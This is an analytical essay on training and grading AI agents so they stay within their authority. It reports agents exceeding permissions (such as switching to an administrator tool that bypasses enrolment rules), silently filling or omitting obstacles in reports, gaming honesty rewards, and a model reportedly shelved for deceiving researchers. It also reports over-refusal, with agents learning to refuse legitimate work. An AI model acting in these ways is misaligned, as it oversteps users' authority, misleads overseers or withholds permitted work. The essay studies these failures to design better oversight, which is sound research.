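The approval rate would be the easiest sign to check. If it rises from one version of the agent to the next on the same tasks, the agent may be asking better questions, or it may be leaving out details that would make users refuse. To tell which, the developer would have to check whether each request named the same file, recipient and level of access as the call that followed it. If the agent asked about risky actions less often without taking them correspondingly less often, that would be stronger evidence of a problem.

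### An honest report blamed for the unfinished task

Suppose a quarterly report needs sales figures from three folders and the agent can open only two. It writes the report without the figures from the third folder and explains why. The user wanted a complete report and gives the conversation a bad grade. In another run, the agent fills the gap with last quarter's figures without saying so, and gets a good grade because the user doesn't check.

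If a grader catches 70% of such substitutions and gives them 0, hiding the gap still earns 0.3 on average, while the honest report earns 0. An automatic check of the finished report would give both runs 0. That removes the reward for hiding the problem but gives the agent no reason to report it.

The agent might therefore learn to leave obstacles out of its closing message. It might also learn to find another way into the third folder, in which case penalising an honest report would encourage overreach. To look for omissions, a developer could compare each "access denied" response in the logs with what the agent later told the user, then check whether the share of unreported denials rises during training.

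This case is also an inference, but there are some related observations. False accounts of what the agent had done made up 10.3% of the failures in the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues studied. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions, so the models were able to report the obstacles. However, a missing file is different from a missing permission, and the result doesn't show that grading caused the omissions.

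Rewarding honesty can also cause problems. According to *CheatBench* (2026), Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Agents can evidently learn to adjust what they report to suit a reward. This makes it more plausible that a completion grade would encourage them to disclose too little, although the reward in that run encouraged too much disclosure.

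### How often finished models overreach

Tests of finished models measure how common overreach is, but they can't show that grading caused it. Establishing the cause would require comparing models before and after training on different grades, as Shen did.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, the broadest of these tests. It expands 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks. Each task has a written instruction, criteria for completion, and a list of actions outside the agent's authority. In one, a user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum but not post there. The sandbox doesn't block the forbidden action, and every task has an authorised way to finish.

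The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in all. A judge model checked each run for completion and, separately, for overreach, and a human reviewer agreed with 97 of 100 of its overreach verdicts. The agents overreached in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. Of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 1,209 (19.1%) included overreach.

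In these totals, about 92% of runs completed the task, whether or not they involved overreach. A completion grade would therefore have provided almost no information about overreach in these tests. Overall, it would have hardly rewarded or discouraged overreach, although pooling four models could hide differences within each. In Shen's tasks, by contrast, the reward increased when the agent broke the limit.

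Lowering the grade for visible harm would still have left much of the overreach unpenalized, because 36.6% of it occurred in tasks where the forbidden action caused no direct safety or privacy harm. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, the agents overreached in 17.9% of runs when the action was directly harmful and 20.8% when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

The overreach rate was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% in other runs. Asking may have reduced overreach, because the simulated user refused any proposal to exceed the agent's authority. Other possible explanations are that more careful agents ask more, or that some tasks make both asking and staying within bounds easier. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and subject area, but they didn't randomly assign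 agents to ask.

The test probably misses some overreach because the judge looked only for the listed actions. Its tasks also have a five-minute limit, and the simulated user answers without the delays of a real one.

Pressure in the task can also lead to overreach. In 87 matched pairs, AuthorizationBench's agents overreached more under ordinary pressures than under malicious instructions planted in the environment (23.5% compared with 17.6%). *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) found that a competitive objective led agents on shared infrastructure to exceed their assignments, and that stating the payoff made this more common. They did so only when the action was among the options listed for them. In these experiments, changing the task affected overreach without any new training, so a high rate in a finished model isn't enough to show that its training grades were at fault.

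The same caution applies to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model fell short on safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks. An incomplete grade could produce such behaviour, but so could other parts of training.

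### Disagreement about when to ask

A developer could tell graders to mark a run down when the agent should have asked, but that works only if the graders can agree on when it should have. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The possible responses are to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information, or refuse. The scenarios include 48 matched pairs designed to differ in only one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes moving a thumbnail to the trash in one scenario and deleting it permanently in the other.

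Three computer science students labelled every scenario. At least two agreed on 149 scenarios, but all three agreed on only 79. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.543 for whether the agent should act at all and 0.437 for which of the four responses was right. In scenarios with a majority label, about one in six individual labels differed from it. A grade based on one person's opinion would therefore often depend on who gave it.

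The students were also fairly tolerant of actions that nobody had requested. In 12 pairs of cases, they judged the same action after an instruction to do it and after a narrower instruction, such as to review a calendar rather than change it. The share of votes for acting fell only from 80.6% with the direct instruction to 52.8% with the narrower one, and the majority still favored acting in eight of the 12 narrower cases. Graders like these would probably approve some actions that count as overreach under a strict reading of the instructions.

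The ten models reacted much more strongly to the narrower instructions, acting 78 to 100 percentage points less often. This might be a reason to use a model as the judge, but the models' answers also depended on how Pochampally asked the question. Across five equivalent formats, how often a model chose to act varied by 4.2 to 52.5 points, depending on the model.

A model's judgement also poorly predicted what it did when carrying out the task. Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks with simulated tools, including a way to ask the user. Every model asked less often than it had when judging the proposed action. The rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 40.0% to 6.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

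The drop may have several causes, because the tasks no longer showed the proposed action or mentioned permission, and they used a different response format. Grading a model's stated judgement could therefore improve its answers without making it ask for permission more often in practice.

Written rules considerably reduced the uncertainty. When a policy stated what required approval, the three models that Pochampally tested chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time. The test cases were short and artificial, but the results suggest that much of the difficulty arises when it is unclear what the agent is authorized to do.

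### Extra access that users want

Counting every unnecessary call as overreach would make the grade stricter, but some users welcome the extra help. OverAct tests this with 720 requests in areas such as banking, healthcare and email. For example, when a user asks for a bank balance, the agent might also retrieve recent transactions and card details. OverAct compares the agent's calls with the smallest set that would answer the request as worded.

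On average, the seven models made between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many calls as necessary. They made few extra calls when the request was precise, but about 2.7 times the necessary number when it was vague.

Human raters then judged 340 of the extra calls:

| Wording of the request | Unwanted | Neutral | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 93.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Moderately specific | 79.0% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
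| Vague | 63.9% | 20.5% | 15.6% |
| All extra calls | 71.2% | 17.0% | 11.8% |

Most of the extra access was unwanted, but penalizing every extra call would also penalize the 11.8% that raters wanted. That rule looks safe for precise requests, although that row includes only 30 calls.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a simple account of why an agent might make extra calls. Let θ be the probability that a call is necessary, c⁻ the cost of leaving out a necessary call, and c⁺ the cost of making an unnecessary one. The agent does best to make the call when

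$$\theta > \frac{c^{+}}{c^{-}+c^{+}}$$

If a missing call is nine times as bad as an unnecessary one, the agent should make any call with more than a 10% chance of being necessary. OverAct's completion score penalises missing calls and ignores unnecessary ones, so c⁺, the penalty for an unnecessary call, is zero, and the threshold is also zero. An agent trained on that score alone would do best by making every call that has any chance of being necessary, and could get full marks by using every tool it has.

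The paper presents the formula as a way to interpret the results, not as evidence of how the models decide. The models may also have learned to make extra calls from examples of thorough answers, even if no grade rewarded those calls.

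## Scoring the permission decision separately

A developer can leave the task grade as it is and score the permission decision separately. In the report task, the open link would count as overreach and the request for approval would count as correct, whatever the client thinks of the attachment. The developer then has to decide how to combine this score with the task grade and which calls should receive it.

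### What the agent knew at the time

A verdict on a permission call shouldn't depend on what happened afterwards, such as a leak or a refusal.

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) produces such verdicts with a program that checks each tool call against written permission rules. Before each call, the program rebuilds a list of known facts from the conversation so far. It separates the user's words from text returned by tools, so an email claiming that the user has approved a transfer can't authorise the transfer by itself. The program can block forbidden calls while the agent works, or count them later in a stored run. Below, v is that count and u is the task grade.

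### Penalty, gate and constraint

The simplest design subtracts a fixed penalty λ for each violation:

$$r = u - \lambda v$$

A gate instead voids the task reward after any overreach:

$$r = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } v = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } v > 0 \end{cases}$$

A constraint treats violations as a separate cost and limits their average number to d:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[u] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[v] \le d$$

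In practice, training enforces the constraint with a penalty whose size changes. After each batch, it compares the average number of violations with the limit and adjusts the multiplier λ by a small step η:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\bar{v} - d)\big)$$

In both of the original runs of the report task, the agent shared the folder openly. The last two rows show runs in which it shared the folder with the client alone:

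| Run | Task grade | Penalty of 0.5 | Gate | Constraint, with λ at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open link, right report | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Open link, wrong report | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −2 |
| Client only, right report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Client only, wrong report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the fixed penalty, the successful run with the open link still scores higher than the careful run with the wrong report, because the good task grade more than offsets the penalty. How much this matters depends on what the agent gains by overreaching. In the version of the task where some clients can't open a narrowly shared folder, the open link raises the chance of a good grade by 0.08, and a penalty of 0.5 easily outweighs that. If the link raised the chance by 0.6, the agent would still gain 0.1 on average after the penalty. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains models that control robots, makes the same criticism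 of fixed penalties.

Tu and Tu used an additive reward. It gives 0.60 for success, 0.20 for sufficient evidence and 0.10 for correctly handing a decision to a human, and subtracts 0.20 times a measure of excess privilege. A separate term subtracts up to 0.75 if the agent attempts something the environment blocks. A successful run with one full unit of excess and no blocked attempts therefore scores 0.60, while a failed run that gathered its evidence and stayed within its authority scores 0.20. Even so, successful uses of excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79% of test runs. The penalty was probably large enough because the agent could finish these tasks without overreaching. The result also varied between training runs. On a smaller test set, the three trained models finished 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3% of runs successfully and within their authority.

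The gate ensures that a high task grade can't make up for a violation, but it gives a violation the same score as an honest failure. If the agent can't finish a task within its authority, it gets 0 for stopping and at worst 0 for overreaching, so it loses nothing by overreaching in the hope that the checker misses it. And if every run in a group fails or breaks a rule, all of them score 0 and the agent can't learn from the differences between them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore recommends keeping penalties for unsafe actions active in every run and gating only extras, such as a bonus for finishing in fewer steps.

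*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes ruling out runs with violations before comparing how useful the rest are. This also prevents success from making up for a violation. But if training dropped the violating runs, it would compare careful runs only with each other, and nothing would discourage the agent from choosing the open link.

The multiplier rises while the agent overreaches more often than the limit allows, until it exceeds whatever the agent gains from overreaching. But *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that this approach guarantees compliance only on average. With d = 0.01, an agent could overreach 100 times in 10,000 runs and still satisfy the constraint, and training would favour using those violations where they gain the most reward. That may be acceptable if the violations only leave file names slightly untidy, but it is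 hard to accept if they involve customer records.

None of the three designs would discourage the open link if the comparison group contained only the two original runs. Both runs have the same violation, so subtracting the group average removes the penalty, and the gate scores both 0. A group comparison can favour narrow sharing only if the agent shares narrowly in some runs.

### A comparison on simulated driving

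Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compared the designs on a task with no permissions in it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path. Violations included causing a collision and leaving the drivable area, and the constraint limited each kind to 1% of runs. These are the results on real scenes:

| Training reward | No collision at fault | Stayed on drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
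|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 89.1% | 62.5% | 0.968 | 0.445 |
| Gate | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Constraint | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

With the weighted sum, the model made more progress by leaving the drivable area more often, so it gained task reward through violations. The best of the four weighted versions scored 0.623 overall, below the starting model. The constraint worked best but reduced progress somewhat, and on these difficult test scenes the model still broke both rules in the table more often than the 1% limit. In a simpler grid game, the constrained agent's violations rose towards the limit, as one would expect if it treats the limit as an allowance.

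Girgis and colleagues also changed how GRPO combines the two signals. As the example of the very harmful run showed, dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of a large penalty. They standardise the task grade and the cost separately before applying the weights:

$$\hat{A}_i = \lambda_R\,\frac{u_i-\bar{u}}{\sigma_u} - \lambda_C\,\frac{v_i-\bar{v}}{\sigma_v}$$

The weights λ_R and λ_C add up to 1 when there is one constraint. Standardising the combined reward instead gave an overall score of 0.743.

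Standardising the task and violation signals separately can also make them cancel. In the group of four report runs, the successful run with the open link gets +1 for the task and −1 for the violation, so with equal weights every call in it gets zero. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discards runs with such conflicting signals so that training can concentrate on the others. For permissions, that would remove the clearest examples of overreach that helped the task succeed. It seems better to keep the run and apply the two signals to different calls.

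### Putting the blame on the forbidden call

Yu's training method separates the permission decision from what follows it by cutting short the runs that break a rule. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model carried out banking, travel and office tasks in which some tool results contained malicious instructions. Yu paired successful runs that broke no rule with runs that broke one, cut each rule-breaking run right after the first turn containing a forbidden call, and trained the model to prefer the runs without violations. In the report task, both original runs would end at the open link, so the later request for approval would receive none of the blame.

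To see whether the verdicts mattered, Yu also trained models with other kinds of runs to avoid:

| Runs the model learned to avoid | Test runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2% |
| Failures without a violation | 31.9% |
| Runs in which an attack succeeded | 22.0% |
| Any failures | 20.2% |
| Runs with a violation, cut at the forbidden call | 10.3% |

Learning from ordinary failures hardly helped, so the model needed examples of the violations themselves. The evidence that cutting at the right place helps is weaker. Violations occurred in 16.9% of test runs with a random cut and 9.2% in the matching version with the exact cut, but this difference could be due to chance.

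Overall task completion rose from 35.5% to 39.9%, but on travel tasks that required the agent to change something, it fell from 64.3% to zero. Yu concludes that verdicts are most informative when the same kind of action is allowed in some situations and forbidden in others. Without enough cases of both, a model can avoid violations by never taking the action, which may be what happened on the travel tasks.

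### ToolPrivBench and the choice of a narrower tool

ToolPrivBench, a benchmark Yang and colleagues published in June 2026, tests whether agents choose tools with more power than they need. It has 544 scenarios in eight areas, including databases, healthcare and business. Each scenario offers three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones. Two judge models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six could complete the task alone, so the low-privilege tools are always adequate.

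The tools are simulated. The first call to each low-privilege tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call succeeds. High-privilege tools work immediately. The agent has five turns, and it fails the test if it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege tools.

Combining the paper's results for its five types of risk gives these totals for the eleven models:

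| Model | Scenarios with excessive privilege |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% |

Harmless errors account for much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In one example with a smaller model, a user wanted to enrol a student in a biology course. The normal enrolment tool was briefly unavailable, so the agent switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed every enrolment rule.

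Yang and colleagues then tested whether general safety training would help, using AgentAlign, a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut a Qwen2.5 model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's excessive use of privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For a Ministral model, the harmful score fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, while excessive use of privilege fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. This is not very surprising, because the requests in ToolPrivBench are harmless, so learning to recognise harmful requests gives a model no reason to refuse them.

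Instructions to prefer low-privilege tools reduced the problem, but less so once tools began to fail. The researchers therefore trained three small Qwen models, first on 1,994 example runs and then with GRPO on 1,199 new tasks. The reward put the possible runs in order:

| What happened in the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent succeeded with low-privilege tools alone | 1 |
| It tried all the low-privilege tools but didn't succeed with them alone | 0.3 |
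| It used a high-privilege tool before trying all the others | −1 |
| Anything else | 0.1 |

Premature use of a high-privilege tool gets −1 whether or not the task succeeds. An adjustment for length and efficiency can add at most 0.1 or subtract at most 0.6, so premature use always ranks lowest. Unlike the gate, this reward also ranks failing without a violation above committing one.

After training, excessive use fell to 27.0% of scenarios for Qwen3-8B. It was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length before acting. General abilities barely changed in the 8B model, but the ordinary 4B model lost 3.3 points on a test of tool selection. The training tasks used the same pattern of errors as the test, so the models may partly have learned that retrying usually works.

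This reward scores the permission decision but still assigns one number per trajectory. When the agent tries the normal enrolment tool and then jumps to the administrator's tool, both calls get the advantage computed for a run that scored −1, although the first call was correct. In the report task, if the open link counts as the high-privilege tool, both original runs score −1, and GRPO applies that score to the request for approval too.

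### Rewarding a request for confirmation

Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, reward the request itself. They sort situations into types and define the correct behaviour for each:

| Situation | The agent earns the reward if it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary request | calls a tool without asking for confirmation |
| Malicious request | calls no tool and clearly refuses |
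| Harmless request for a sensitive action | asks for confirmation and follows the answer |
| Tool output with malicious instructions | alerts the user, asks for confirmation and follows the answer |

For sensitive actions, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\,C \wedge \big((y=1 \wedge A) \vee (y=0 \wedge \neg A)\big)\,\big]$$

C means the agent asked, y is 1 if the user said yes and 0 otherwise, and A means the agent went ahead. R_format checks the form of the output. During training, a program answered yes or no at random.

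An agent that asks permission, is refused and stops earns the full reward under this design, whereas a completion grade would penalize it for the user's refusal. If sending an email counts as sensitive, both original runs of the report task earn the reward, even the one that attached last year's report. That is the right score for the permission request, but it doesn't depend on whether the attachment was correct, so a developer would still need a task grade. The reward also wouldn't depend on the open link unless the developer classed changes in access as sensitive.

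Sha and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on all four situations:

| Score | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive requests | 0 | 97.3 | 0 | 86.2 |
| Malicious requests | 0.9 | 99.9 | 5.6 | 99.2 |
| Ordinary tasks, own test | 56.0 | 92.5 | 75.0 | 94.6 |
| Ordinary tasks, Berkeley test | 95.3 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 67.3 |
| Ordinary tasks, Berkeley "Live" test | 75.2 | 54.7 | 74.8 | 42.2 |

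Sha and colleagues wrote the tests in the first three rows. The last two rows come from a public test of whether models call tools accurately, on which the larger model lost 28 and 33 points. The researchers describe the general loss of ability as small, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Their results don't show whether the models asked needless questions, refused, or called tools badly.

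### Withholding blame from calls that changed nothing

A separate permission score doesn't remove the task grade's misplaced blame. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, address this for models that answer questions about images by running code, for instance to enlarge part of a picture. They make the model give a short answer just before the tool call and another after it has considered the result. Each answer scores +1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing, and the value of the call is the difference:

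$$\Delta = r(\text{after}) - r(\text{before})$$

The method then decides which parts of the run receive the advantage from the final answer:

| Before the call | After the call | Where the final answer's credit or blame goes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The whole run gets credit |
| Right | Wrong | The call and what follows get blame |
| Right | Right | Only the reasoning before the call gets credit |
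| Wrong | Wrong | Only the reasoning before the call gets blame |

In the last case, the method assumes the call was a reasonable attempt at a hard question. A second, weaker signal based on Δ still applies to the whole run unless the call turned a right answer wrong.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 68.1% on twelve visual tests, compared with 63.7% for the best similar agent. Removing the routing lowered the average on five of the tests from 72.0% to 70.0%.

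The idea would suit the request for approval. In the bad run, the agent was already going to attach the wrong file before it asked, and it still did so afterwards, so the request made no difference and should get no blame. The open link in the good run also made no difference and should get no credit. But TACO treats a call and everything after it as one block, so withholding blame from the request would also withhold it from the wrong attachment. An office version would need to test whether each call made a difference and withhold blame only from the calls that didn't.

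Even then, it would handle refusals badly. If the agent was about to send the right report and the user said no, the value would fall from +1 to 0 and the request would get the blame. The open link would get no blame, since it didn't affect the result. TACO's routing could reduce the noise from the task grade, but a developer would still need a separate score for permission.

### When the agent asks about everything

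An agent rewarded for asking permission may learn to ask all the time, and some tests would not detect this. On two public security tests, Sha and colleagues counted any confirmation request as recognising the threat, so a model that asked before every action would score very well.

The usual answer is to charge for needless questions. *PACT* (2026), which trains household robots to ask for help, uses a cost c for each question:

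| | A question was needed | No question was needed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot asked | 1 − c | −c |
| The robot didn't ask | −1 | 1 |

If p is the probability that a question is needed, asking is worth p − c on average and not asking is worth 1 − 2p. The robot does better to ask when

$$p > \frac{1+c}{3}$$

With c = 0.2, the agent should ask when a question is at least 40% likely to be necessary, which is too high a threshold for dangerous actions. If the penalty for a missed question is 20 instead of 1, as in the earlier example of a harm worth 20 tasks, the threshold falls to about 5%. The penalty should therefore depend on the possible harm, because a single value for every permission call will produce too many questions about trivial actions or too few about serious ones.

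Too high a penalty for asking also delays useful questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a blocked agent that can search for missing information or ask a human. The agent asks at once when the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches when it is 8, and after six when it is 60. But an agent can't find authorisation by searching, so a developer probably shouldn't penalise a request that the permission rules plainly require.

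In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge when to ask. They removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each programming or database task. A question about one of these gaps added 0.3 to the agent's reward, and an irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. At the end, the agent also received the share of the gaps it had found. With five gaps, an agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of them gets 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6, while an agent that asks nothing gets 0. An agent that finds all five gaps with five questions gets 2.5.

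After training, the model asked more of the necessary questions, a larger share of its questions were relevant, and it completed more tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved its performance on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests it had learned something general about recognising missing information. It is unclear whether this would carry over to permissions, because an agent can have all the information it needs and still lack authority.

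### Following the letter of the rule

The confirmation reward depends on whether the agent asked and obeyed the answer, not on whether the user understood the question. In one example from Sha and colleagues, the agent asks for confirmation before deleting a directory but gives only the name of the deletion tool. A user who approves this hasn't necessarily approved deleting that directory. ToolPrivBench's reward has a similar gap, because an agent can raise its score from −1 to 0.3 by making a superficial attempt with each low-privilege tool before using a powerful one.

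A developer can close part of the first gap by tying each approval to the exact call, including the file, the recipient and the level of access, so that the approval no longer counts if the call changes. Closing the rest requires training on matched cases that differ in one feature, like the pairs in DelegationBench. For example, the user might ask the agent to publish a folder in one case and to send it to a single client in the other. An agent that makes the link public in both cases fails the second, and one that never does so fails the first. An agent that asks for permission in both loses credit in the first, because the user has already authorised the public link.

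### When the verdict itself is wrong

Training on permission labels can also teach the agent the labellers' mistakes. The three students who labelled DelegationBench, for instance, often disagreed. A developer could average their labels, so that a request that two want and one doesn't gets a third of the full credit. This gives contested cases less influence than clear ones, but it doesn't help if the labellers all make the same mistake.

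Written rules give more consistent verdicts, but they can repeat the same error. Among the successful training runs in Yu's study, 71 contained a call that the rule checker would deny. In 26 of these, the user had requested the change that the call made. Training on those verdicts would teach the agent to refuse legitimate work, while the violation rate measured by the checker would improve.

Developers therefore need to report missed requests and needless requests separately, and to check them against cases that the training rules didn't label. *AgentBoundary* (2026) similarly reports task success, unsafe behaviour and excessive refusal as three separate results. A combined figure can be misleadingly high. If only 5% of actions need approval, an agent that never asks makes the right choice 95% of the time.

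Two models can ask relevant questions at the same rate but differ widely in how many of the missing facts they ask about. Trinh and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on database tasks before training, and 54.3% of each model's questions were relevant. But GPT-5.4 asked about only 22.7% of the missing facts, while Claude asked about 61.2%.

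## Using graded conversations to change what an agent may do

A developer can also change the agent's permission rules instead of training the model. These rules determine which tool calls run automatically, which need approval, and which the agent can't make at all. A new rule takes effect immediately. A developer might want to let grades set the rules, so that a tool starts to run automatically after enough good conversations and needs approval again after bad ones.

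In the report task, though, a bad grade for attaching the wrong file would also make it harder for the agent to search files and read the contact list. Each satisfied client would also bring the agent closer to opening folders to everyone without asking.

### Proposals for moving a tool between classes

*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) gives each of an agent's skills one of four trust levels: drafting actions only, acting with approval, acting while a human checks a sample, or acting freely with later audits. It doesn't specify how results should move a skill between levels. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) calculates an agent's readiness for more authority as 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk. But the weights and thresholds are design choices that nobody has calibrated against real failures.

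*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes letting an agent with a high enough reputation score earn standing permissions for low-stakes tasks. If that score came from task grades, an agent that overreached could still gain wider access by finishing its tasks.

In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), promotion requires evidence of competence at the particular skill and a recorded human authorisation, but demotion is automatic when quality falls. This seems sensible, because a mistaken promotion can cause harm, while a mistaken demotion mostly wastes time. Each demotion does add approval prompts, though, and people give prompts less attention as they accumulate.

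### One culprit among twelve calls

Suppose a run of twelve calls, each to a different tool, gets a bad grade because of exactly one call, and nothing else distinguishes them. A developer who restricts one of the tools has a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, of choosing the right one. Restricting all twelve would also restrict eleven harmless tools. Failure attribution can improve on these odds, but judge models still often identify the wrong step.

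More runs help, but detecting a small difference takes many of them. If 20% of runs without a certain tool get bad grades, compared with 25% of runs with it, a developer would need about 1,100 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, the tool might only be a sign of difficult tasks, like the approval requests in the runs with an outdated contact list.

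### Inferring faulty calls from graded runs

Multiple-instance learning is a branch of machine learning that infers labels for single items from labels on groups. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of drug discovery, where chemists can observe whether a molecule has an effect but not which of its many possible shapes produced it. For agents, the items are calls and the groups are conversations.

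The standard assumption is that a group is positive if it contains at least one positive item. If Y is 1 for a bad grade and yᵢ is 1 when call i is faulty, then

$$Y = \max(y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n)$$

Good grades are very informative under this assumption, because one good run clears every call in it. Here is a small record, treating each tool as either always faulty or never faulty:

| Run | Searched files | Shared folder | Sent email | Grade |
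|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Good |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bad |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bad |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Good |

Runs 1 and 4 rule out the file search as the cause. The fault could lie in the sharing, the email or both, and more runs like these wouldn't show which. Regression on whole-run grades has the same problem. A run in which the agent shares the folder without sending an email would help. If that run got a good grade, the email would be to blame under the standard assumption.

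That could still be a mistake, because sometimes only the combination of actions is faulty. Carbonneau and colleagues compare this to recognising a photograph of a beach, which needs both sand and water. The leak that required both an open link and a public post is similar. To rule this out, the developer also needs a run in which the agent sends the email without sharing the folder, which is easiest to arrange in a sandbox.

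A method can predict every grade correctly and still blame the wrong tool. In the table, a rule that blames only sharing predicts all four grades correctly, and so does one that blames only the email. Carbonneau and colleagues conclude from earlier comparisons that the best method for labelling groups is rarely the best for labelling items.

The standard assumption is doubtful for permissions, because under it one satisfied client would be enough to clear the open link. Tools also aren't consistently faulty. The same sharing tool can be right for one recipient and wrong for another. A developer could label narrower kinds of call, such as sharing a customer folder outside the company, but would then have fewer runs of each kind to learn from.

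### What 300 clean uses show

Before letting a call run automatically, a developer will want to know how often it fails. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\text{max}} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 clean uses, the bound is 1%, so an agent that makes the call 1,000 times a week could still cause up to ten failures a week.

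Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the harm is. In the earlier choice between asking and acting, one harmful run counted as much as 20 completed tasks, and asking lost 5% of tasks through refusals. Acting without asking is better only if fewer than 0.05 / 20 = 0.25% of runs cause harm. Supporting the claim that the rate is that low takes about 1,200 uses without harm.

The bound also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If users notice only one failure in ten, 300 uses without a complaint support only the claim that the failure rate is below 10%. The same limit applies if a human checks a random tenth of the calls, because only those 30 count as evidence.

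Complaints are a particularly poor way to measure an agent's failure rate, because a user has to notice the harm, connect it with the agent and bother to report it. Regulatory guidance likewise advises against using voluntary reports to assign frequencies to a drug's side effects, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

Also, 300 calls are not always 300 independent tests. If the agent shared 300 files with the same colleague, the record provides little evidence about how it would handle sharing files with a client.

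### Approvals as labels for single calls

Approvals avoid the attribution problem because each answer concerns one call. They also leave a large record, but a user may approve a call without judging it.

Anthropic published data on this in August 2026, when it made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews tool calls and blocks dangerous ones, replacing most approval prompts. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in showing that the classifier does better than people.

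Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. They do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Better evidence comes from a controlled test in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, with one prompt in each session showing a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

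The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is a sign of approval fatigue. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files.

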